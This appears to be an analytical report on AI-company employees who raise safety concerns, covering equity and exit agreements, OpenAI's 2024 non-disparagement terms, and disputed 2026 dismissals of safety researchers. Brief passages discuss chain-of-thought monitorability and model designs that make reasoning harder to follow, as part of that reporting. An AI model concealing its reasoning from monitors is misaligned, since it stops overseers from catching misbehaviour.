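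Coxon believes industry leaders still hide how worried they are. In a thread quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Nobody outside those conversations can check this. Marks' remark that senior staff are the most concerned is consistent with Coxon's account, but he and Coxon worked at the same company, where such worries are unusually common.

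Employees can also feel pressure to appear more worried than they are. If the chief executive warns of catastrophe and most respected colleagues agree, an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated has a reason to hide that view, and perhaps to sign a petition they don't really believe in. One anonymous Meta employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that people had exaggerated the advanced security capabilities of the newest models, but still wanted new laws. Counts of dissenters may therefore be too low at companies that discourage talk of danger and too high at those that encourage it. The list of signatures doesn't show whether Anthropic's large share reflects greater worry, less fear of speaking or more pressure to agree.

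Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) hid their names, even though the two companies with the most signatories had endorsed the text. Some may have feared their managers, but others may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers online. The count of named signatories is not exact, because it includes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who says he signed with his real name but the organisers preferred his pseudonym.

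A confidential survey would be a better way to find out what employees think. AIWI has designed one with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the university's ethics board has approved it. AIWI asks employees whether they know of concerns that somebody could raise, what would stop them from speaking, and which channels they would use. It has promised to publish a report.

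Even a good report would have limits, because respondents choose whether to take part, and people who are already worried are probably more likely to answer a whistleblowing charity. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it hard to compare Anthropic with xAI. AIWI also promises not to collect metadata, but then says it will detect impostors by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean something harmless, but the employees with most to fear could reasonably decide not to answer.

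Survey researchers can use a list experiment to reduce employees' fear of being identified. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask how many are true, but not which ones. The other half get the same four and a sensitive one, such as "My company has broken a safety promise." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 per cent of employees believe the sensitive statement, without any of them having to say so individually. A precise estimate needs a large sample, which is hard to get from companies with only a few thousand employees.

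## How pay, shares and contracts affect an employee's willingness to speak

Employees who say nothing about a broken promise may be protecting their shares. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) reports share packages of $4 million to $15 million for senior AI leaders at fast-growing private companies, often more than half of their total pay. The company can delay employees' ownership of those shares, decide when they may sell them, and sometimes take them back.

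### Vesting and permission to sell

Shares usually vest in stages. Suppose an engineer joins with a grant of $4 million in shares that vest over four years, with a one-year "cliff" before which none vest. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets no shares. At twelve months she owns $1 million in shares, and about $83,000 more vests every month after that. Whether she resigns or the company dismisses her, she normally loses any unvested shares.

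New employees usually have to work for twelve months before they receive any shares, a condition known as a vesting cliff (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. It reportedly wanted new employees to take risks without fearing that they would lose their jobs before receiving any shares. OpenAI probably made the change mainly to compete for researchers, and presumably had technical risks in mind, but a new hire who criticises a safety decision gets the same protection.

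Employees of a private company cannot sell their vested shares on a stock exchange. They usually wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy shares from its staff. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, about $11 million each on average, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. Staff had to wait two years before they could sell, so an employee could own valuable shares long before receiving any money from them.

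*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI held at least eight share sales in five years. Anthropic, which is younger, held its first in May 2025 and another in early 2026. These sales matter because employees may owe tax on shares they cannot yet sell.

An employee who has sold $11 million of shares can afford to lose a job more easily than a colleague who has sold none. But that employee may still hold far more shares than they sold, and so may have a lot to lose.

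### The OpenAI exit agreements

For several years, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares, which they had already earned. Employees expect to lose only their unvested shares when they leave.

OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. From 2019, they also risked losing their equity. OpenAI then paid staff in profit participation units, which entitled them to a capped share of its profits. When they joined, they agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past disputes, and few employees seem to have given the requirement much thought.

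The document they received on leaving also banned them from disparaging OpenAI for life. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed the terms, wrote in a passage Willison quotes that "even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it". Anyone who broke the agreement could be liable for any damages OpenAI suffered.

According to Vox, OpenAI gave at least two people seven days to sign. One who refused hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still have owned his units but might never have been able to sell them.

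Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that the equity at stake was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He explained that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

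Vox published Piper's report on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. Sam Altman responded publicly the next day. He said that OpenAI had never "clawed back anyone's vested equity" (Davies 2024, *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*). He also said that he had not known about the provision and should have.

A few days later Vox published leaked company documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* pointed out that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the terms. Altman signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held employees' equity. Those documents allowed that company to cancel the vested units of anyone who did not sign a release, reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero, and choose who could sell.

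The signatures prove that Altman approved the documents, but not that he had read or understood those clauses. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said his team had noticed the problem about a month before the scandal. His signature was on a letter that told departing staff to sign or lose their vested units, so his account is hard to accept without further explanation. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge.

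On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism and dropped the ban from its standard exit paperwork. According to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*, the ban still applied to people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

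*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, and found only five who had publicly said they were released. The estimate came from an incomplete list of former staff, some of whom replied that they had never signed. Five is probably an undercount of those released. One former employee said he had been released but thought he was still forbidden to reveal that the agreement existed, so he asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning it. Others may have stayed silent for the same reason.

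In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the agreements broke federal rules protecting people who report wrongdoing. Five senators then wrote to Altman asking for assurances. The Commission has not disclosed any action on the complaint, according to AIWI. It generally keeps investigations confidential, so its silence does not mean it found the agreements lawful.

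AIWI describes Kokotajlo's equity as "risked" in one place and "forfeited" in another. "Risked" is correct if OpenAI's statement that it cancelled no equity is true. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say he "gambled the money" and attribute the company's retreat to media coverage. The timing supports that attribution, because by Kwon's account OpenAI had known about the provision for a month but announced no change until after Vox published its story.

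### What current agreements allow

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had also routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. He said it would still honour mutual agreements.

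McCandlish also said people were free to disclose that they had signed, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about this. Another forum user objected that the agreements they had seen clearly forbade disclosure. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic had used more than one version of the agreement.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies say about their current contract terms. AIWI reports scores from the edition of the AI Safety Index that was current in January 2026. Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements could not prevent staff from reporting safety concerns. OpenAI and Google received 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received zero because they had published no such assurance, which does not prove that their contracts forbid criticism.

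OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns prohibits retaliation and tells employees that they may report to government agencies. AIWI questions whether the protection against retaliation is legally binding. According to National Law Review, the company replaced its profit units with ordinary restricted stock units in January 2026. Restricted stock is easier to understand than a capped claim on profits, but a company can still attach conditions to it.

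Removing a non-disparagement clause helps less than it may seem to, because confidentiality agreements usually remain. A former OpenAI employee who had signed the exit agreement made this point in reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. They could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting their decisions. They said confidentiality had held back criticism more, as had the fear that companies would become less willing to collaborate or make life harder for colleagues. Researchers' wish to seem like neutral experts also discouraged criticism. This is one person's experience, and they had sold all their OpenAI shares by then, but it suggests that people sometimes stay silent for reasons other than money.

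### Coxon's unvested shares

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Mills that employees there had to stay for six months before any shares vested, so he left two months too early to receive any. The headline on Mills' article is slightly misleading in describing him as having given up his equity, because he never owned those shares and Anthropic did not take anything from him.

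Coxon's departure is useful evidence of his motive. He could not profit from Anthropic's shares by exaggerating the dangers of AI, which some people suspect researchers do to make their companies' products seem more powerful. He said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If he had cared mostly about money, he could have waited two months and then published the same warning.

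Nobody has published the value of the shares Coxon would have received, so we cannot compare his sacrifice with Kokotajlo's risk. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his former employer, and these may have made it easier for him to leave Anthropic with nothing. Because OpenAI is one of Anthropic's main competitors, he could also have profited from criticism that damaged Anthropic alone. But he criticised both companies, and the temporary ban on more capable models that he thought might be needed would probably have reduced the value of his OpenAI shares.

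Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares. They gave up less, so their resignations are weaker evidence of conviction, but they may have been freer to speak afterwards. Kokotajlo, by contrast, was willing to risk most of his family's wealth for the right to criticise OpenAI. By OpenAI's account he kept the equity, so his later criticism went against his own financial interest.

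### Leaving or arguing

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and can give them a reason to argue first.

The option of a good job elsewhere can make employees less willing to speak up. If a rival will match a researcher's pay and shares, she may prefer moving there to spending a year arguing with managers who are unlikely to change their minds. Hirschman found something similar on the Nigerian railways. The customers with the most reason to complain could send their goods by lorry, and when they did, the railway lost the people most likely to press for improvement. Likewise, an AI company whose most worried researchers leave may have fewer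 arguments about safety but no better safeguards. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter, now work at Anthropic. They still criticise the industry's practices, but they can no longer argue with OpenAI's managers as colleagues.

The same job offer can also make arguing safer. Managers who want to keep a researcher have a reason to listen if they know she could easily leave, and she will suffer less if they fire her. The offer does little, though, if she is easy to replace or if the rival wouldn't hire her after a public dispute.

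Unvested shares make it expensive for an employee to resign or to be dismissed for speaking. Because they keep people from leaving, their effect can look like loyalty, but loyalty in Hirschman's sense can encourage an employee to speak up. OpenAI's exit agreements went further by trying to keep people from speaking after they had left.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an employee has $2 million in unvested shares and believes that speaking publicly carries a 30 per cent chance of losing them. Her expected cost is 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the expected cost falls to $200,000. If the chance is 30 per cent but she has $5 million in unvested shares, the expected cost is $1.5 million.

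Suppose a rival offers her a job with new shares. Let *U* be the value of her unvested shares and *p* the chance that she loses her job and those shares if she speaks. Let *R* be the value of the rival's shares and *q* the chance that the rival would still hire her after a public dispute. If she speaks and tries to stay, her expected loss is *p*(*U* − *qR*). If she accepts the offer and leaves quietly, she loses *U* − *R*. The table gives invented examples with *U* at $2 million and *p* at 30 per cent.

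| Rival's offer | Chance that it survives a public dispute | Expected cost of speaking | Cost of leaving quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | $600,000 | $2,000,000 |
| $1.5 million | 100% | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| $1.5 million | 50% | $375,000 | $500,000 |
| $1.8 million | 50% | $330,000 | $200,000 |

Speaking out is much safer for her if the offer is certain to survive it. She would then lose the $500,000 difference only if her employer dismissed her, whereas she would certainly lose it by leaving. If the offer has only an even chance of surviving, leaving quietly costs her less than speaking out once the offer is worth more than about $1.65 million. Critics are therefore most likely to leave without saying anything when they have a generous offer that they could lose by speaking.

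The $600,000 expected cost is an average, since she will lose either $2 million or nothing. Someone who has already sold $11 million of shares might accept that risk, but a colleague with the same unvested shares and no savings might find it frightening. The average doesn't show how serious the loss would be for a particular person, such as Kokotajlo, who risked losing most of his family's wealth.

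The value of the shares can also change quickly. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. If an employee's unvested shares had risen in proportion, with no dilution from new shares issued to investors, a $2 million holding would have grown to about $12.4 million, and the same 30 per cent risk would have had an expected cost of $3.7 million. She would have had about six times as much to lose, even if her opinion of the company's safety promises had not changed.

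The calculation leaves out consequences that are hard to put in dollars. A foreign employee may depend on the company for permission to live in the country. In the United States, someone on an H-1B work visa who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, obtain another immigration status or leave. Employees may also lose friends, or worry that managers will punish the colleagues who worked with them.

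Influence inside the company is even harder to value. An employee who helps decide whether a model is safe to release may do more good by staying quiet in public than by giving one interview and losing that role. This can be a good reason for silence, but it is also a convenient one, because people can easily overestimate how much their managers listen to them. The calculation also has no figure for the benefit of speaking. If a warning prevents an accident, the public gets most of the benefit, but the employee who gave it bears nearly all of the losses from speaking.

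Individual cases like Coxon's and Kokotajlo's cannot show whether employees generally become more outspoken after their shares vest or after they sell them. A researcher could use OpenAI's two-year rule to study this by comparing employees who had just become eligible to sell in October 2025 with those who had joined slightly too late. The researcher would ask both groups in confidence whether they had raised or suppressed a safety concern. Because the two groups would have joined at nearly the same time, a large difference between them would be good evidence that money affects willingness to speak. There are too few public critics to make a reliable comparison by counting them alone.

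## Dismissals after dissent, and how to tell retaliation from discipline

Several people have lost jobs at AI companies after criticising how those companies handled safety or ethics. The companies normally say that something else caused the dismissal. An employer would say this whether it had a good reason or was retaliating, so a denial is weak evidence on its own.

### OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

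Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang all worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025, before they joined the company, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging developers to preserve monitorability, which is people's ability to catch misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought a reasoning model writes before it answers. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

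OpenAI then changed its models' design so they could compute for longer before writing each piece of text, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. The change seems to have made the models more capable, but may also have made their reasoning harder to follow. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one.

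Most public information about the next few weeks comes from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a copy, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

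Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had made Korbak its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. The two men talked on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups, while Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

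All three researchers had also spoken publicly. Wang wrote that it was "hard to overstate how dangerous speeding towards RSI is", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Balesni gave his estimate of the risk of extinction in support of a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. But one commentator whom Zvi quotes thought they had also defended the company against criticism they considered unfair.

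On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI announced an internal inquiry into the leak. Its security team questioned Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October, and OpenAI's later statement also dates them to that week.

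Each of the three reports being given a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email.

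She says OpenAI gave her access to that inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. By her account, the department did not, and her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says that when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but did not publicly explain what it did object to.

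On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its September promise to let outside evaluators work inside it, to preserve monitorability, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

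OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns or speaking out. They also claimed for the first time that the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was.

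### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides accept that the three had criticised the direction of AI development and that OpenAI knew it. They also agree that Korbak and Balesni had communicated with Greenblatt on Signal and that Wang had opened a message in an executive's inbox. OpenAI says that it had not approved Signal and that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

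The main factual dispute is about confidential information. All three say they never shared any with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, which could mean leaking it but could also mean discussing permitted subjects somewhere the company could not monitor. If the messages have been deleted for everyone in the conversation, they can't show whether anyone leaked. Employees who use disappearing messages for work may protect themselves from hackers, but they also lose what could be their best evidence if they are accused of leaking.

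The source of The Information's story is unknown, and so is what happened to the other employees OpenAI questioned. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, and it may have legal reasons to do so. It could still give the three a written account, which they could then publish.

Later events have not settled the matter. On 23 October, NPR broadcast the first interview with Korbak and Balesni since their dismissal, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026). The two researchers repeated their claim that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

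The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. Instead, on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. That counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI dismissed the researchers to get rid of outside scrutiny. But Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

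California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same day over the Hugging Face attack. The state blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Proving the claim about culture would make retaliation more plausible, but it would not show why OpenAI dismissed these three people.

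### Earlier dismissals

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In November 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She said she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met her conditions, which included telling her who had objected. She also sent an email to an internal group criticising Google's record on diversity. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately because parts of the email did not meet its expectations of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work and that she had submitted it a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks.

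Press reports said Mitchell then used automated scripts to search her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

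The best-known earlier case at OpenAI is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* in April 2024 that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, but it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

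Aschenbrenner gave his account that June. He said he had written a memo about weak security at OpenAI and shown it to board members after a serious security incident, and that HR had reprimanded him for it. The alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment, about six months before his dismissal. He said OpenAI had told him the security memo was why it was dismissing him rather than just warning him. Zvi notes in *OpenAI #8* that these details come from Aschenbrenner. OpenAI later told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

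Managers could have had another grievance against him. After OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, about 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI could have used the leak as a pretext to dismiss him for disloyalty in that dispute, which would not be retaliation for raising a safety concern.

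In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy. The campaign group Demand Progress presented the dismissal as a response to warnings she had given inside the company. According to its *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), she had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Her warnings seem to have stayed private until her dismissal, so they were not public dissent, but an employer can also retaliate against private complaints.

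Devin Kim sued xAI on 9 June 2026. He says he warned the company's leaders that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and answers about weapons, and that he forfeited shares when xAI dismissed him. The law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw summarises his complaint in *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. The firm advertises for clients with similar complaints, so its summary is sympathetic to him.

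### Tests for pretext

Four kinds of evidence can help show whether an employer's stated reason for a dismissal is a pretext. Courts weigh similar evidence, but many complaints about voluntary commitments never qualify for legal protection.

**Timing** is the easiest test to apply, though it is also the easiest to misread. A dismissal days after a complaint is more suspicious than one two years later, but if an employee complains often, almost any dismissal will fall soon after a complaint. Kim's allegation is the most striking by this measure, because he says xAI dismissed him days before he was due to present his safety findings to its leaders. In the OpenAI case, the researchers' public warnings and the leak inquiry came within weeks of each other, so the timing fits either retaliation or discipline.

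**Treatment of others** is usually the most informative evidence. If employees who had not dissented did the same thing and kept their jobs, the employer probably had another reason for the dismissal. Gebru's colleagues made this argument against Google, saying that nearly half of the papers submitted for review arrived with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. If they were right, Google held Gebru to a deadline that it let others miss. Her ultimatum could still explain her departure, since an employer could accept it whatever it thought of the paper.

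The same test favors Google in Mitchell's case. In 2021 Motherboard reported, based on a leaked document, that Google had dismissed 36 employees in 2020 over security matters, and that most such allegations concerned confidential information. So Google also punished this kind of conduct in people who were not famous critics. Similarly, OpenAI dismissed Izmailov along with Aschenbrenner for alleged leaking, and Izmailov was not known for protesting about security. But he had also worked on the safety team, so he is not a perfect comparison.

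**Consistency** means that the employer gives the same reason to the employee, to colleagues and to the public. An employer can dismiss different people for different reasons and still be consistent. OpenAI's first statement mentioned "accessing and handling" sensitive information, which could cover both Wang's email access and the others' Signal messages. An inquiry into one leak might well find unrelated misconduct. The later reference to a further breach is harder to assess, because a company might hold back its best evidence to spare its former employees, or might add a vaguer accusation when people did not believe the first one.

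**Clarity of the rule** matters because an employer can use a vague rule to punish almost anyone. Google presumably did not need to explain that employees should not copy colleagues' private data. OpenAI's rule on outside researchers is less obvious, since the company had authorised Balesni to speak to Greenblatt and assigned Korbak to work with METR. A written ban on unapproved messaging apps would still have applied to both men, but the public has not seen one, and nobody has shown how strictly OpenAI enforced any such ban.

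| Dismissal | Timing | Others who did the same | Consistency of the reason | Clarity of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, 2020 | Days after her ultimatum and email | Many reportedly submitted papers late | Google cited a resignation, an email and faults in the paper | Two weeks' notice, reportedly seldom enforced |
| Mitchell, 2021 | Eleven weeks after Gebru left | Google dismissed others over security | Broadly unchanged after her suspension | Clear |
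| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Months after his security memo | OpenAI dismissed Izmailov too | His account conflicts with OpenAI's | He disputes that the document was sensitive |
| Beiermeister, 2026 | After her warnings, interval unclear | Unknown | No known change | Clear, but she denies the conduct |
| Kim, 2025 | Days before a safety presentation, he says | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Korbak and Balesni, 2026 | Weeks after public warnings and a leak | OpenAI questioned others, outcome unknown | OpenAI later added a further breach | Disputed |
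| Wang, 2026 | As above | Unknown | OpenAI had no problem with the access itself | OpenAI had granted the access, she says |

Mitchell's dismissal is the easiest to defend as discipline, though anger at her protests may have made Google less lenient. Aschenbrenner's would be the clearest case of retaliation if OpenAI said what he claims, because the statement would amount to an admission. The tests hardly help with Beiermeister's, because the question is whether she discriminated against somebody, and the evidence is private.

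The case of Korbak, Balesni and Wang is unresolved. Retaliation and discipline can overlap. OpenAI may sincerely have objected to the Signal messages but suspected these employees because they had argued for more openness with outsiders. A manager may forgive a loyal colleague for breaking a rule but dismiss a critic for breaking the same one, without deciding to punish criticism. The employer would then be telling the truth about the broken rule but omitting why it chose to enforce it.

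### An illustrative calculation

All three researchers dismissed by OpenAI were outspoken, which looks suspicious. How suspicious it looks depends on which employees we compare them with, as some invented figures show.

Suppose 10 per cent of a company's staff are outspoken about safety, and it dismisses three people without regard to their opinions. The chance that all three are outspoken is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so coincidence seems a very poor explanation for three such dismissals.

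Now suppose the company was investigating only staff in touch with outside evaluators, and that 70 per cent of those are outspoken, because people who worry about safety tend to seek out such work. The chance that all three dismissed employees are outspoken is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, which is high enough that the pattern would be unremarkable.

Each figure is the probability that three dismissals would look like this if the company ignored people's opinions, not the probability that the company is innocent. To judge the company, we also need to know how likely retaliation seemed beforehand. Suppose we thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the company was picking out critics, in which case all three would certainly be outspoken. The probability of retaliation then rises to 99.6 per cent with the first comparison group, but to only 42 per cent with the second.

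By Balesni's account, OpenAI's investigators were looking for contacts with Greenblatt, so the second group better matches the inquiry they carried out. But it may be the wrong group if the inquiry was biased. The leak concerned Astra's design, and anyone who knew the design could have been the source. If OpenAI examined the people who talked to evaluators because it already disliked their opinions, comparing only those people would hide the retaliation, because it would have happened when the company chose whom to investigate. The fair comparison is with everyone an impartial investigator would have examined.

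OpenAI could provide much better evidence than this calculation by saying, without names, what happened to the others it questioned. Suppose it had questioned ten people, seven of them outspoken, and dismissed three of the seven. If the three quiet people had also used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the case for retaliation would be strong. If only the three dismissed researchers had used disappearing messages, and their four equally outspoken colleagues had kept their jobs, the company's account would be much easier to believe.

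News coverage also distorts the comparison. Journalists are more likely to hear about the dismissal of a known critic than about that of a quiet engineer who sent a file to a friend. A list of publicized dismissals will therefore contain many dissenters even if companies punish leaks impartially.

### The evidence for a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet because they fear being treated as someone else was, even if that treatment was not retaliation. *Understanding AI* points out that OpenAI would have a strong incentive to deny retaliation if it had occurred, so its denial gives the remaining staff little reassurance. An employee who cannot tell whether the denial is true has to allow for the possibility of retaliation.

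The direct evidence is second-hand. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. Wang said people were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Both are well placed to hear such things, but they are in a dispute with the company, and frightened colleagues are more likely than contented ones to contact them. Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, predicted that the dismissals would chill "any employee dissent". Her prediction is plausible, but she had not seen it happen.

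Zvi noticed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the case, although they often post about the company's affairs. They may have been afraid, but they may also have been following legal advice, unsure of the facts or reluctant to discuss colleagues' employment in public.

At least one senior safety employee, David Robinson, did speak out. He led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major releases, resigned in early October, and published an essay in The Atlantic saying that the company's culture was broken. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) also reports that Aleksander Madry, who once ran the team that assesses catastrophic risks, decided to return that month to work with Pachocki on safety. Robinson criticised the company only as he left, so his essay doesn't show that those who remain feel safe criticising it. Madry's return shows that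 at least one prominent researcher did not regard safety work there as hopeless, though Pachocki had asked him back and he may feel more secure than a junior employee.

Some OpenAI employees were already afraid to speak out before these dismissals. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over publication. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Two months earlier, many signatories of the Right to Warn letter had withheld their names. The dismissals therefore cannot explain all of the silence after October 2026.

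A researcher could measure the change by comparing how often safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised their employers before and after October. That would be tricky because Jacob Coxon's resignation had encouraged an unusual number of people to speak in September, so some decline was likely anyway. A confidential survey would be more useful if it asked employees whether they had decided against raising a specific concern, and whether the dismissals were the reason.

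If the three researchers did mishandle confidential information, OpenAI would have good reason to want other employees to be more careful. It can discourage leaks without discouraging criticism if employees know exactly what the rule is. Otherwise, cautious employees will avoid even the conversations with evaluators that the company says it welcomes. The clear rules the three asked for would help whichever account of their dismissal is true.

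### Reassignment, restrictions and exclusion

Companies can also penalize dissent without dismissing anyone. They can move critics to other teams, restrict what they publish, or leave them out of meetings. These critics keep their pay and shares but may lose the influence that made staying worthwhile.

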